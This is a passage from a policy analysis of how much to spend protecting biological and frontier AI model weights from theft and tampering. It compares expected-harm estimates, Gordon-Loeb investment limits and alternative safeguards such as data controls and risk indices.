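Small groups may also be more likely than states to attempt an attack. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that states were unlikely to carry out large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It added that terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly tried, but had limited success because the weapons are hard to make.

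Suppose a stolen copy has a 10% chance of reaching such groups. A biological model would then add $50 million of expected harm a year for four years, until a free model matched it. A language model can substitute for expertise that small groups lack, so it would add $1 billion a year, but only for half a year.

| Illustrative figures, in $ million | Extra harm from the state's own use | Extra harm if the copy may spread | Total | Harm prevented by protection |
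|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight biological model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed biological model, public data | 10 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Closed biological model, private data | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Frontier language model | 20 | 50 | 70 | 7 |

Stealing the language model now does the most harm. Stealing the private-data model does about 1.7 times as much harm as stealing the public-data model, down from three times. Two-thirds of the harm from stealing the public-data model comes from people who could not rebuild it, so the state's replication cost does not affect that share.

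The 10% is a guess, and there is no public case of a state passing stolen weights to anyone. A state has good reasons to keep a copy to itself, since a leak could reveal the theft and arm its enemies. But it might lose control of the copy. The NSA lost some of its hacking tools in 2016 and 2017, and criminals and foreign governments soon used them.

It is also unclear how much a small group would gain. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans with a frontier model. Plans are easier to improve than laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomized study of 153 people in which mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory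 tasks. But in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Chan and colleagues expect state programs to gain less relative to their existing capabilities. But they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a program also has specialists, private data and advanced equipment. This is a reason not to treat the state's own use as a minor part of the total.

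Hardware would limit the spread of a language model more than that of a biological one. One ordinary chip can run a small protein model, while renting the 64 chips assumed earlier for a stolen language model would cost $1.7 million a year. If that expense prevented half of the harm caused by the language model's spread, its total would drop to $45 million and the private-data model would rank first again. But someone with enough chips could run the language model for others, so the expense might prevent less than half.

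### Basic protection for small models

A low-priority model can still deserve some protection. Suppose a university laboratory spends $50,000 a year on hardware login keys, separate accounts and alerts for unusually large downloads, and this lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The spending is worthwhile if a theft would do more than $500,000 of expected harm. A theft would exceed that threshold if it raised the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than one in two million.

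*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar tools for sensitive biological data, including limits on how much a user can download in a given period and fake records that reveal an intruder who opens them. Most of these tools would also work for model weights. A download limit suits weights particularly well because a thief needs the whole file, while an ordinary user never has to copy it.

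Such measures would probably not stop a determined state, but they would force it to replace a $10,000 break-in with a larger operation. Even the top cyber powers can run only a limited number of larger operations a year. The measures would also stop less capable thieves, who might be more likely to sell the model.

A university's main obstacle to securing a model may be its openness rather than money, since students and visitors come and go and researchers are used to sharing files. Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, secure computer systems where approved scientists bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. For models trained on the most hazardous data, these systems should also prevent users from exporting the weights. One well-run facility could protect many laboratories' models for less than each would spend alone. However, it would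 be a more attractive target and might not have enough chips for large training runs.

### Falling costs and the life of protection

If coding agents or other advances make models cheaper and faster to rebuild, protecting any one of them is worthwhile for less time.

Suppose the rebuild time for the private-data model starts at three years and halves each year. If we count only the state's own use, protection prevents $6 million of harm in the first year, $3 million in the second, $1.5 million in the third and $750,000 in the fourth, when protection costs more than the harm it prevents. The developer should therefore prefer security it can set up within months to a system that takes years to build. The rebuild time may fall more slowly than this, since better software does little to speed up experiments on living cells.

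A frontier company is in a different position because it keeps replacing its best model. The same building, staff and access controls can protect each new version, so they may be worth paying for even if every version loses its lead within a year.

### How much to spend

The Gordon-Loeb model, which two economists published in 2002, gives a rough limit on what protection is worth. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it before extending it. An attack happens with probability p, succeeds with probability v and causes a loss ℓ. Spending an amount z on extra security lowers v to S(z, v), and each dollar achieves less than the one before. The defender chooses z to maximize:

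(v − S(z, v)) × p × ℓ − z

Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two formulas for S they considered, the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × p × ℓ. In the example with possible spreading, the expected loss is 30% of the total extra harm. The limit on yearly spending is then $3.3 million for the public-data model, $5.5 million for the private-data model, $7.7 million for the language model, and zero for the open-weight model. The assumed $1 million for each closed biological model is well within its limit. The $50 million assumed for the language model is more than six times its limit, so risks other than biology would have to justify most of it.

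The two formulas differ on who benefits most from the first dollar:

S = v ÷ (az + 1)^b

S = v^(az + 1)

The positive numbers a and b describe how effective the spending is. Under the first formula, the first dollar lowers the chance of a successful attack by a × b × v, so it helps most where attacks are most likely to succeed. Under the second, the reduction is a × v × (−ln v), which shrinks toward zero as v approaches 1. The first dollar then lowers the chance about a quarter as much at v = 0.9 as at v = 0.3. The first formula seems to better fit a neglected university server, where a few simple fixes help a lot. The second seems to better fit a frontier company facing the most capable states, where a small improvement may not stop anyone.

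The 37% Gordon-Loeb limit also takes the probability of attack as given, whereas a state picks its targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who, like the defender, weighs costs and benefits. In that model, the limit is generally too low, and a defender may sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss. For the language model that would be $70 million, enough to cover the $50 million. The biological risk alone might therefore justify frontier security or fall far short, depending on how the attacker behaves.

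Callegaro and colleagues add that security becomes less effective as technology changes, so a developer has to keep paying for it, and that attacks tend to come in clusters. In their simulations, a defender that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed plan. For a laboratory with little money, this suggests keeping some in reserve for the weeks after an attempted break-in.

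### Tampering

Ranking security priorities by the harm from theft leaves out attacks that change a model without copying it. The trade publication SecurityWeek mentions that some attackers may want to manipulate weights rather than steal them. Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight biological model, but an altered version could reach everyone who downloads it. A hospital using that version might get wrong answers about which mutations are harmful.

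Replication cost is irrelevant to this risk. How many people use a model and what they use it for are a better guide to security priority, and could rank a popular free model above all the closed ones.

The basic defense against tampering costs almost nothing. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file, and users check that their copy produces the same code. This does not help if an intruder alters the weights before the developer calculates the fingerprint, so the developer still has to control who can change the original. It also does not detect theft, since a skilled intruder can copy the file without changing it.

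### Ranking biological models by capability

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues would rank biological models by what they can do, and test first for abilities that could help cause a pandemic or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. They put these abilities first because a transmissible disease can keep spreading, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. They would rather test for general abilities than check models against a list of known pathogens, because a list can miss new threats. Developers would run the tests before release, having decided in advance which results call for which safeguards.

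The proposal concerns which models to test, and a model that does badly on the tests might still be easy to rebuild. But the results could create new targets for theft. Pannu and colleagues mention, as one safeguard, giving only selected users access to a model through its developer's server. A laboratory that would otherwise have released the model's weights publicly would then have to protect them.

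RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have already ranked some tools in their Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and marked 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the most concerning tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open-source, so protecting weights could matter for at most five. Protecting those five at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, compared with more than $1.1 billion for every tool in the survey.

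A list of closed tools marked red would be a much better starting point for weight security than a list of expensive models, though it would still need an estimate of how long each tool would take to rebuild. The Index's overall scores can't be used directly, because they cover a tool's availability as well as its capability. A widely available tool is easier to misuse, but there is no point in stealing it. The Index also can't include a model that a company has kept entirely secret.

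Chan and colleagues note that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. Developers had apparently not been holding back the riskier tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues write in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which tools it assessed, so developers may not know which ones are riskier. This secrecy avoids showing thieves which tools to target, but it also leaves laboratories unaware that they might need better security. RAND plans a calculator that would let developers assess their own tools, but only governments would receive the more detailed results.

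### Putting data, access and materials first

Other researchers would prioritize different safeguards. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, compared proposed safeguards by feasibility and impact and chose seven to develop first. Protecting weights from theft is not among the seven, which include removing dangerous knowledge from models, filtering what biological tools accept and produce, enforcing existing rules on materials and equipment, and improving disease surveillance.

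This order makes sense against most attackers. Controls on materials work equally well whether someone stole a model, rebuilt it or downloaded it, while guarding weights prevents only theft. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing, so blocking any one of these could help.

The argument is weaker for states, which can make many of their own materials. The RAND strategy described by Axios treats public health preparedness as deterrence, because an attack is less tempting if the victim can contain the outbreak. Preparedness works against states too, and it does not depend on how the attacker got the model. However, a thief with the weights avoids the developer's filters, so a developer that relies on filters has more reason to guard the weights.

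Bloomfield and colleagues make the strongest claim for data controls. They think restricting the most sensitive new data may be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological models, because computing power and coding skill are now widely available. Good data controls would also make it safer to release some models openly, and those models would not need guarding. But the plan assumes that models get dangerous abilities from closely related data. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to revise it if models could generalize well enough from ordinary data to gain those abilities.

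### Putting frontier weights first

Nevo and colleagues focus on frontier models, whose weights they consider more important to protect as the models become more capable. Brent and McKelvey (2025) support the concern about biology in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where they argue that general-purpose models had already raised the risk of biological weapons by 2025.

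Recent progress strengthens this position. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, a job that used to need specialized models. Axios reports that the company withholds protein design and other research biology abilities from general users of its most capable model. A thief with the weights could get abilities that ordinary customers can't buy, and could also use the same copy for hacking or military planning, which specialized protein models can't do.

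However, guarding weights does not by itself keep a model hard to replicate. According to a RAND study, algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. If a frontier company's methods leak, its rivals can build equivalent models sooner, so stealing the weights gives a thief less of a lead. Guarding the weights then prevents less harm, even though more people have a dangerous model.
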